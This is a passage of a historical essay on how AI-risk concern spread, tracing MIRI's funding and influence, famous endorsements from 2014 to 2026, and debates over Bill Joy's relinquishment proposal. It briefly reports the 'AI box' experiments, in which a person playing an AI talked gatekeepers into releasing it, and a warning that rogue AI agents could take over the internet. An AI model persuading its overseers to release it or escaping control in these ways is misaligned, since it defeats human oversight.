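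The first years produced a good deal of text and one software project. In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long treatment of how to design a machine's goals. In July the institute began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help build the AI, but canceled the project in 2003.

Yudkowsky also tested the common objection that people could keep a dangerous AI locked in a computer with no outside connections. He played the AI in a text chat, and another person played a gatekeeper who had to keep it in. The gatekeepers let him out in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts his record at three successes in five attempts. These results are poor evidence about real machines, because there were few subjects and Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret. But they are a fair example of what persistence is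 supposed to do, which is to keep work going on an objection when it isn't in the news.

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. The institute got its director first, when Tyler Emerson took the post in March 2004. He put out the institute's first bulletin in May.

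In the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) thanked nine donors for gifts totaling roughly $9,000 in March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 of this in a single gift, and three of the others were giving $10 a month. The institute was looking for people to match $10,000 in donations so that it could pay Yudkowsky "a subsistence salary". It was also planning a website, timed to coincide with the film *I, Robot*, to argue that Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics would not make a machine moral.

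In the same bulletin, Emerson announced that the institute meant to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote that the design was nearly complete, though much of the theory of friendliness remained to be done. The institute would not begin, he said, until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. The development team had two confirmed members. According to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of the tax filings, the institute's balance at the end of that year was about $32,450.

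A reader of these papers in 2004 would have had little reason to expect the Singularity Institute to be the group that mattered. Its plan required far more resources than it had, and its one engineering project had failed.

### Thiel, the Summits and LessWrong

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where more people had money and an interest in computers. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations up to $100,000, and by February 19, 2006 other donors had given the full amount. Less than two years earlier the institute had been asking for a tenth as much. Thiel joined its board of advisers, and he or his foundation kept giving until 2015.

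In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford, with Kurzweil and Thiel. Hofstadter's symposium there in 2000 was a one-time event, but the institute held a Summit every year through 2012.

The prospective donor found that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577, that admission was free until 2008, and that the event made a surplus in 2010.

The institute now depended on large gifts. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. The prospective donor had expected many small contributions from enthusiasts, and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch".

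Yudkowsky meanwhile wrote the material for his book on rationality as blog posts. He published them first on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006, and then used them to start his own site, LessWrong, in February 2009. He had meant the posts to attract programmers for the AI project, but they attracted readers, donors and researchers instead. The institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of it there. In 2010 he began a Harry Potter novel about a rational Harry, and Timelines credits it with introducing the institute to several of its larger donors.

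Most of this writing was not about AI risk. It included several hundred essays on cognitive bias and a piece of fan fiction, an unlikely way to begin a campaign to put the issue on the public agenda. But the institute lasted long enough for its side projects to produce results, an advantage that a one-off warning doesn't have. In December 2009 the argument also reached students, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the third edition of their standard AI textbook.

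### Theft, criticism and a new name

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that somebody had been stealing from the institute. The loss came to $118,803, equal to nearly a fifth of the institute's gross receipts of $631,794 that year. Timelines attributes the theft to two former employees. The institute pressed criminal charges and soon made Labenz its chief compliance officer.

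Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. His notes (Karnofsky 2011) put its spending at around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and some fellows got room, board and $1,500 a month. The staff were working on decision theory, academic papers and the two books on rationality. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, wanted to assemble a panel of experts, called the Persistent Problems Group, to sort out the literature on subjects like nutrition.

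Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's controversial premises, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity. But he doubted the institute had the right people, and asked for patents, publications or products that would impress an outsider. The staff answered that they had little to show partly because they had done "a lot of changing paths", and gave Flare as an example. They also thought publishing work useful for building AI could be dangerous.

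In May 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, read a draft of the post (Karnofsky, 2012) and replied that he generally agreed with its complaints about the institute's past organizational competence. He thought some other complaints were wrong but conceded that the institute had never answered them clearly in writing. This was an embarrassing admission after twelve years, and it counts against the idea that persistent groups steadily improve their arguments.

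Muehlhauser then cut the institute down to one kind of work. It sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on January 30, 2013, and announced in April that it would do less outreach and more mathematics. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives its income and spending from 2010 on. These are some of the years:

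| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 |

If persistence did keep the issue alive, it did so for very little money. The institute spent about $3.6 million from 2010 to 2013. Even if it had spent as much in every earlier year as it received in 2009, which it certainly did not, its total spending from its founding through 2013 would be about $10 million. Elon Musk gave that much to another AI safety organization in 2015 alone.

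The table can also support a less flattering reading. After thirteen years of steady work the institute was still tiny, and its income grew fast only after 2014, when famous people had begun to talk about AI risk and AI was improving quickly. The money for 2021 came mostly from cryptocurrency, including $15.6 million from one anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists 4,488 donors since 2000 but only ten who have given $500,000 or more, and four of those ten are known or described as cryptocurrency developers or investors. Nobody could have planned for that in 2000, when cryptocurrency did not exist, but the institute could take the money because it was still operating.

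### How the work reached other people

The best-documented link is to Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. In 2007 he found Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" and spent most of a year reading the rest of Yudkowsky's writing. He emailed Yudkowsky, met him for four hours in a Panera Bread near San Francisco, and wrote the institute a check for $5,000. By around early 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. In 2012 he gave nearly $200,000 to co-found the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he later co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

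Tallinn and Yudkowsky both told *Popular Science* about the meeting. In an earlier source, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a phone call and follow-up emails, Tallinn said the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He considered that its most important contribution "by far", and admitted he knew little about its research.

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, almost four years before there was an institute. People could still read his essay or Joy's online eleven years later without any organization behind it. But after reading Yudkowsky's, Tallinn found more than a thousand further articles, an author who answered his email, and a charity to give to. A reader equally moved by Joy's essay in 2007 would have found Joy investing in clean energy.

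The route to Karnofsky is nearly as clear, and the documents date from before anyone knew it would matter. In June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) explained that several people had asked for GiveWell's opinion of the institute. The writer knew of the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with Vassar. The interview, the call with Tallinn and the critique followed over the next two years. Karnofsky met the institute's people again in October 2013 and January 2014. At the January meeting, transcribed in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Yudkowsky still did not know what Karnofsky thought about existential risk.

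Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell under Karnofsky, gave the institute $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. It gave $3.75 million more in 2017, after an outside machine learning researcher praised one of the institute's papers. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, its grants to the institute totaled more than $14.7 million. Six years passed between GiveWell's first blog post and the first grant, and throughout that time critics could argue with someone at the institute, whereas Joy gave his critics no comparable opportunity after 2003.

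Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the 2011 call with Tallinn. He was skeptical, and said that the institute's ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply "at all to what actually happens". Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before there was an internet. Amodei had therefore heard the argument by 2011, though the call doesn't show that it changed his mind.

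The link to DeepMind, the laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, is weaker. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at that year's Summit. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), retelling a *New York Times* story, describes how Hassabis won Thiel over at a party in Thiel's house by talking about the bishop and the knight. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor. The Summit and the institute's circle probably brought the men together, but Thiel was a venture capitalist and might have met them some other way. People sometimes call Tallinn an original backer, but he corrected this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that he was not in the first round and that his fund ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

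Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in 2023 and wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, so his remark is weak evidence. But if he was right, the institute helped bring about what it feared, and gained some of its influence on the issue by making the danger more immediate.

Other people were also working on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who advised the institute but never worked for it, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He might well have written such a book without Yudkowsky. In 2011 Tallinn counted only "2-5" safety-conscious research groups, depending on how one counted, and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute told donors that it had worked on the problem longer than anybody. With so few groups, losing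 any one of them might have mattered. The evidence of the institute's influence is limited. Tallinn and Karnofsky became interested through the institute and its blogs, but the evidence that it affected the laboratories is mostly about who attended which parties.

### What persisted

The institute changed so much that it is odd to credit it with persistence. Between 2000 and 2013 it changed its city, its directors and its name. It dropped its plan to hire a team and build a seed AI, along with two software projects, Flare and the later OpenCog. In 2004 it argued in print that anyone who wanted to hasten the singularity should hasten the development of AI, and protect the singularity by making the AI friendly. Today it wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human machines, which is closer to what Joy proposed.

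The tax forms show that the change was gradual. From 2007 the stated purpose was to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and to foster a community of researchers. From 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise to improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology. The 2013 version began with the aim of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", whoever created it. It still listed building such a machine, but last and only "as necessary". MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the filing for 2024, opens with the same words.

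The institute kept one question and a few of the same people, but not one plan. The question was how to ensure that a machine smarter than people wants what is good for them. Yudkowsky was still chairman and head researcher in 2024, on a salary of $599,970. Edwin Evans, who gave $7,000 in the spring of 2004, matched donations with Tallinn in 2010 and was on the board in 2024. Joy's essay did not contain the institute's question, so it is too simple to say that the small groups kept his issue alive after he dropped it. They were working on a different one, and in 2000 they still favored building the machine.

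Dropping so many plans may also have saved the institute. If it had kept trying to build a seed AI with a handful of volunteers, it would probably have ended as a failed software project. This pattern fits Hilgartner and Bosk's expectation that a problem's promoters will keep redefining it. But it poses a difficulty for the theory of persistence, because continuing to work while changing the work whenever it fails is hard to distinguish from luck.

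### The groups that faded

People tell the Singularity Institute's history because AI became important, so using it to argue for persistence risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy only by the cases in which it succeeded. If dozens of small groups worked just as steadily on other dangers and came to nothing, the institute's success is no evidence that steady work makes an issue last.

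In 2000 the Extropy Institute was older and better known than the Singularity Institute. It ran the email list on which Yudkowsky announced the Singularity Institute's tax exemption, and its members had discussed unfriendly AI before Joy wrote. Its board closed it in 2006, saying its mission was essentially complete, although it had set out to overcome aging and had not done so. Its main legacy was its members, several of whom had already moved on to newer groups, so their work continued after it closed.

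The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology is a better test of the case for persistence. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded it in December 2002 to study the dangers of molecular nanotechnology and to prepare governments for them. Like the Singularity Institute, it had a couple of committed people, one subject and very little money. They published papers, wrote a blog, gave talks and recruited a task force of outside experts. By about 2010, Treder had taken a post elsewhere and the center had nearly stopped work. It had kept going for several years when the Singularity Institute had little more to show, but nobody built a molecular assembler and no donor like Peter Thiel came forward.

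The Lifeboat Foundation has lasted much longer, for over twenty years. Eric Klien started it soon after the September 11 attacks to protect humanity from catastrophes, with separate programs for asteroids, engineered diseases, nanotechnology and AI. It has put thousands of people on its advisory boards, but it has remained mostly a website with a blog and some books of essays, and it is hard to name a law, a laboratory or a large grant that resulted from its work. Lasting was plainly not enough, since the foundation worked on AI risk in the same years as the Singularity Institute and could draw on the same later rise in public interest. It had no one like Yudkowsky writing hundreds of essays that strangers wanted to read, and it divided its effort among many dangers.

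These are only three cases, all groups that people still remember. Others must have folded without leaving a website or a tax filing, and each would lower the success rate further.

An issue's success may also cause a group to persist, because groups need donors, and donors prefer subjects that seem to be making progress. This probably explains much of the institute's growth after 2014. It does not explain why Yudkowsky and his friends carried on from 2000 to 2005, when AI was out of fashion and the institute was living on gifts of a few thousand dollars. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology went through similar years, but the technology it was preparing for did not arrive.

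## The case for prominence: famous endorsers from 2014 onward

By early 2014 the Singularity Institute, now renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been working on its subject for more than thirteen years, but few people outside its circle had heard of it. Over the next twelve months Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates all said publicly that intelligent machines might be dangerous. In April 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), a year-old group that had helped bring this about, said it was pleased that the public conversation was moving so quickly past "Are these concerns legitimate?"

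People who credit prominence think 2014 did more for the issue than the previous thirteen years. Hardly any newspaper readers can check an argument about a machine that nobody has built, so they judge the argument by who is making it, as do editors, ministers and donors. A young researcher who would hesitate to cite a blog can cite Hawking. A single interview with him also reached far more people than have ever given money to MIRI. On this view, the small groups supplied some of the material, but the famous endorsers would otherwise have found it elsewhere or thought of it themselves.

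Readers can check that last claim by finding out, for each endorsement, where the person got the argument and which organization, if any, wrote the text, gathered the signatures or spent the money.

### Status and intellectual movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to explain how new ideas win a place in a field. Their theory is about movements, meaning collective efforts to pursue a research program that other scholars resist. It has four propositions, which Muehlhauser (2014) put to Frickel in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals object to the main tendencies of the day. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, if its members have places to spend time with possible recruits, and if they present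 their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people in the field.

Status therefore helps to explain how movements start, but the theory does not predict that a famous endorser will make one succeed. It supports the case for prominence only indirectly, because famous people can bring money and prestige. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, explains the first proposition on the grounds that breaking with the mainstream is risky and established scholars are best placed to take the risk. People of lower status do the routine research, organize the conferences and edit the publications.

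The origins of AI risk fit the first proposition badly. A self-taught writer and an email list took up the issue while Moravec, the best-known roboticist in the debate, was looking forward to humanity's replacement. The theory better explains the period from 2014, when the complaint started to spread inside AI research. It also gives more weight than the newspapers did to Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to invent its main technique. Hawking, Musk and Gates, like Joy, had no particular standing in AI.

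Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, published the interview in July 2014, just as famous people were starting to endorse concerns about AI risk. Frickel told him that scientists take comfort in the "largely mistaken belief that science is driven by the best new ideas". He said ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances.

### Four scientists and a film

The first endorsement was a newspaper article, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which the *Independent* published in May 2014. Hawking and Russell wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, the latter a Nobel laureate, in response to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake in history". They added that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the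 problem except a few non-profit groups, and named MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The writers had ties to the groups they recommended. Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute that March with Jaan Tallinn and three others, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. The Cambridge center, which Tallinn had also co-founded, announced the article in a notice titled *Complacency in the face of AI risk* and described Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as its advisors. Hawking and Wilczek joined the institute's scientific advisory board, as did Morgan Freeman, one of the film's stars.

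Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two months after the article, so the book was not its source. Russell had known the argument since at least 2009, when his textbook cited Yudkowsky, and Tegmark was working with Tallinn, who had learned of the problem from Yudkowsky. It is less clear how Hawking came to the argument, but by then he was advising a center that Tallinn had helped fund. These links weaken the claim that the famous endorsers would have taken up AI risk without the small groups.

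The case for prominence is stronger for Hawking's most quoted remark. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The subject came up in an interview about the software that helped him to speak, and no group seems to have arranged it. A writer for The Conversation replied that a concern from "someone as high profile, able and credible" deserved a quick response. Yudkowsky had been voicing the same concern for about a decade without getting a quick response from professors.

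Even so, the following month a skeptical commentator for WGBH (2015) named Bostrom as the person "spearheading this conversation." The commentator thought nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba.

### Musk's ten million dollars

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had already raised the danger with him in 2012, according to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson. Hassabis had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2010.

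In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter on AI safety. According to Wikipedia, Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers signed it. Musk gave the institute $10 million the same month. The institute invited applications and awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers.

Musk's endorsement had the clearest effect of any from these years. His gift let people work on AI safety without leaving their universities. In Frickel and Gross's terms, it provided both resources and recruiting sites. But a small group that persuades a famous person has no say in what he does next. Musk also helped found OpenAI that December, partly out of the same worry, and OpenAI went on to build ChatGPT.

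Gates followed in late January, during a question session on Reddit. He said he was in "the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and agreed with Musk, and two months later he recommended Bostrom's book, so his sources are fairly clear. No organization was behind the remark, and Gates did not set one up to act on it. It was a one-off warning like Joy's, from a much more famous man, and it is hard to find anything that came of it.

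Some of the growing interest in 2014 and 2015 came from the book itself. Miles Brundage sent his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), to the journal *Futures* in September 2014, before Hawking's interview and Musk's gift. In *The AI Revolution*, a very long explanation for a popular blog, Urban (2015) opened the second part with a quotation from Bostrom and wondered why everyone wasn't talking about the subject. Famous names soon became part of the argument. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction on LessWrong, cites Google's $400 million purchase of DeepMind and the ethics board that DeepMind had demanded in response to the complaint that all this sounds like science fiction.

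### Hinton and a single sentence

On May 1, 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, then seventy-five, had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more.

Hinton's case is the best evidence that an expert can reach the conclusion alone, but he had heard Bostrom's argument at least eight years before he acted on it. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect such machines before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. By his own account, he changed his mind because of what the new language models could do, and because identical copies of a digital model can share what each learns, which brains cannot do.

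Nobody organized Hinton's departure or drafted a text for him, but four weeks later his name was at the top of a list of signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2022, published a twenty-two-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Gates all signed it. The center wrote to the signatories, collected their names and released them all on one day. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei headed competing laboratories and would probably not have issued such a statement together on their own.

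Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November and set up an institute to test AI models. The sentence alone does not explain these steps, since the prime minister had met the heads of the same three laboratories a week before it appeared.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it, but no laboratory paused. Gates rejected the idea in an interview with ABC News that year, saying that if you paused only "the good guys" you were probably hurting yourself.

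The institute tried again in October 2025 with a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The signatories were an odd mix that included Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Most of the non-scientists can't have come to the subject through technical work, and the institute had plainly sought a wide range of supporters. The list made news around the world. Eleven months later, the heads of the leading laboratories were still telling one another that someone should slow down.

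### Gates in August 2026

Gates returned to the subject on August 26, 2026, with an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). The essay is the closest parallel to Joy's so far. Like Joy, Gates had made his name in the computer industry and had given interviews timed for the day of publication. Fortune (2026) had the text in advance.

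Bill Gates explained his change of mind to the *New York Times*, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said that AI had improved far faster than he expected, and that the industry was passing milestones it had once said would call for caution. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was now "in a meaningful sense better than I am" at coding, the subject he knew best, he said.

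Gates had a different source on the loss of control. He told GeekWire that he used to think of it as a problem for "many years from now", then cited an August 11 podcast with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a small AI safety group. Greenblatt had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable. The podcast appeared only two weeks before the essay, so it probably strengthened a worry Gates already had. Still, he had got the argument from Bostrom's book in 2015, and in 2026 he was again quoting someone who worked on it full time.

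Most of Gates's essay is about subjects other than AI systems that might do harm of their own accord. An abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, has two sentences on such systems and long passages on jobs, crime and children. Joy's essay had much the same imbalance. Gates wants new national bodies and an international one. He told Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course.

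Gates's essay got immediate replies. Alexander (2026), in *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto*, thought that none of Gates's hopes and fears would surprise readers, but that the essay deserved discussion because Gates was so influential. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson wrote *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (Bryson, 2026) because a journalist had asked her to respond. She agreed with Gates about cyberattacks and autonomous weapons but called the idea of AI working for AI incoherent.

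In *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed with Gates's diagnosis but objected to the proposed tax on AI use, which he compared to taxing keystrokes on a typewriter. He thought existing agencies could do the work. Mills (2026) was hostile throughout *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, and argued that people who invent the future generally fail to predict what follows.

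Fame also had drawbacks. Gates conceded that his wealth and his record at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. He had pulled out of an AI conference in February after the release of Jeffrey Epstein's emails drew attention to his dealings with Epstein. Knox (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could cause 'a billion deaths'*, reported that he made the claim in late September. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, questioned whether any regulation could work, according to Terzo (2026), in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*.

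Gates has at least kept going, though three months is too short to show that he will persist. In early December he published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, with seven steps for legislators to take from January. He has also promised to raise AI with every world leader he meets, which would go further than he did after 2015.

### A resignation two weeks later

Berkowitz (2026) wrote on September 12, in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, that the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness" that week. He attributed this to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Coxon left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

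Journalists had announced such breakthroughs before, in 2014 and again in 2023, so Berkowitz's judgment deserves somewhat less weight. But he had seen Gates's essay appear and fade two weeks earlier, and he did not choose it as the breakthrough. Coxon had little public standing, but unlike Gates he had inside knowledge and a job to give up.

Famous people then joined in. Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a response to Coxon. Altman agreed with Amodei, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That is more than most public statements about AI risk have achieved, and it happened because the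 two men run the companies concerned.

Their position also made them easy to suspect. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026) and told CBS News that the whole thing was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that alarmism without solutions was not leadership, but he also said the United States would propose to China a system for warning each other of AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

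Amodei complicates the contrast between famous endorsers and obscure groups. He had heard the argument by 2011, when he was on the call with Tallinn and Karnofsky and hardly anybody knew his name. He became prominent later, by building the technology. A group that talks to enough young researchers over enough years will have talked to some who later became leaders in the field.

### Whether the groups or the patrons came first

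The main endorsements compare as follows.

| Endorsement | Where the argument came from | Who organized it or spent the money |
|---|---|---|
| *Independent* article, May 2014 | Russell and Tegmark knew the small groups or their work; Hawking's route is unclear | The four writers, three of them advisors to the Cambridge center |
| Musk, 2014–15 | Hassabis, then Bostrom's book | Future of Life Institute |
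| Gates, January 2015 | Musk and Bostrom's book | Nobody |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Bostrom by 2015; later his own reasoning about new models | Nobody |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Differs by signatory | Center for AI Safety |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Differs by signatory | Future of Life Institute |
| Gates, August 2026 | His own use of AI, and Greenblatt | Gates himself |
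| Amodei, September 2026 | The Singularity Institute's circle, by 2011; later his own work | Anthropic |

Those who credit the small groups' persistence can reply that fame worked when a group was ready to use it. Musk's gift became 37 research grants because the Future of Life Institute could run a competition. The Center for AI Safety put the concerns of Hinton and a few hundred others into one sentence that ministers could read in ten seconds. Gates's 2015 remark had no such group behind it and led to nothing. Joy had no such group behind him in 2000 either.

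Those who credit prominence reply that rich or famous patrons created the groups. The Future of Humanity Institute began with a gift to Oxford from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, co-founded the Cambridge center with Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from a co-founder of Facebook. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

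This is true, but it shows the importance of money more than fame. Few newspaper readers would have known who Tallinn was, and he gave money because Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him. Through Tallinn, Yudkowsky's essays influenced the Future of Life Institute, and so Musk's grants and the statements of 2023 and 2025. The Singularity Institute had little to do with Rees's and Martin's interest in catastrophe.

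The dates are also a problem for the defenders of persistence. The Future of Life Institute was two months old when the *Independent* article recommended it and ten months old when Musk gave it $10 million. Musk did not choose MIRI, which was fourteen years old. A few capable people with good contacts can evidently set up a useful organization in under a year. Joy had the means to do the same in the summer of 2000, so he did not need to find a group that had been waiting for him.

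Prominence also cannot explain when famous people spoke. By 2015, Gates and Hinton were already eminent and had heard the argument. Gates made one remark and went back to other work, and Hinton carried on with his research. Each gave a serious warning only years later, after new models had surprised him.

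## The case that Joy's remedy was the obstacle

Joy had fame and money in 2000 but left no organization behind. Some people blame what he asked for. He wanted scientists and companies to stop certain kinds of work, but most readers of his essay in *Wired* were not doing that work, so they had nothing to stop even if he convinced them.

### Agreement without a task

The argument is that a lasting organization needs work its members can do, and that some of this work has to produce results before the cause has won, or people drift away. Relinquishment works only if nearly every government and company able to build a technology agrees not to, and no small group can bring that about. So people who agreed with Joy could discuss his warning but not act on it, and after a year or so the discussion stopped.

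Yudkowsky made much the same argument at the time, as advice about what to do. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he compared relinquishment with selective support, which means trying to speed up the technology you prefer. He wrote that supporters of the second approach did not have to "gain a threshold level of political power before the first benefits materialize". Ten people can start work on a technical problem at once, but they can achieve almost nothing toward a worldwide ban until governments join them.

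In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everybody, some need a majority, and some need only a small group with enough talent and money. He thought winning over a majority could work for people with decades to build a movement. Joy's remedy came close to needing everybody, because Joy himself said that a single person might one day be able to release a plague.

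The Singularity Institute's alternative included research that a graduate student could start on. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) named Joy as someone who had suggested restricting AI worldwide. They replied that a treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. They proposed work for several fields instead. Computer scientists could study programs that rewrite themselves without changing their goals. Neuroscientists could look into copying a human brain in software, as a possibly safer route to AI. Economists and others could model how quickly an AI might improve itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the institute was too small to do all this, and invited co-authors and visiting fellows.

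Even a bad list of jobs can keep a group together. In 2001 the institute asked volunteers to help build a self-improving AI, which it now considers about the most dangerous thing anyone could do.

### Too strong and too weak

Most of Joy's critics in 2000 doubted that relinquishment could happen. Postrel objected to a sentence that begins, "If we could agree, as a species, what we wanted". She answered that six billion people with their own plans do not agree on anything, so whatever Joy concluded from that condition did not follow. She also argued that if almost anyone could use these technologies, verification would require inspectors to watch every garage, basement and bathroom on the planet, when the American authorities could not even find a suspected bomber in the hills of North Carolina. People would also want the technologies for reasons other than weapons. China and India would want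 nanotechnology because it promised material plenty, and rich people would pay for biotechnology to cure those they loved. The Foresight Institute recommended her article to its readers in *Postrel responds to Bill Joy* and regretted that she would not get a tenth of his press coverage.

Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, thought relinquishment both unworkable and wrong. He argued that if only some people gave up the technologies, they would disarm themselves and leave the technologies to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little and might bring an infinite reward. In More's view, Joy made stopping look like a safe bet by leaving out the harm to the billions of people whose diseases the technologies might cure. More called aging and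 death a "serial extinction" that was already under way. He added that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, an objection that a better-designed treaty could not have resolved.

More preferred Kurzweil's idea of "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous designs rather than whole fields. For example, under the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology, a machine that can copy itself should carry its blueprint in encrypted form, so that any copying error scrambles the blueprint and the machines cannot evolve. An engineer can follow that rule without waiting for anybody else. More granted that careless or malicious developers would ignore it, and concluded that open societies had to develop the technologies first.

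Ten years later, the law professor McGinnis (2010) reached a similar conclusion about AI alone in *Accelerating AI*. He argued that AI was so central to modern military power that giving it up would strengthen "the worst nations on earth". He wanted the government to support friendly AI instead.

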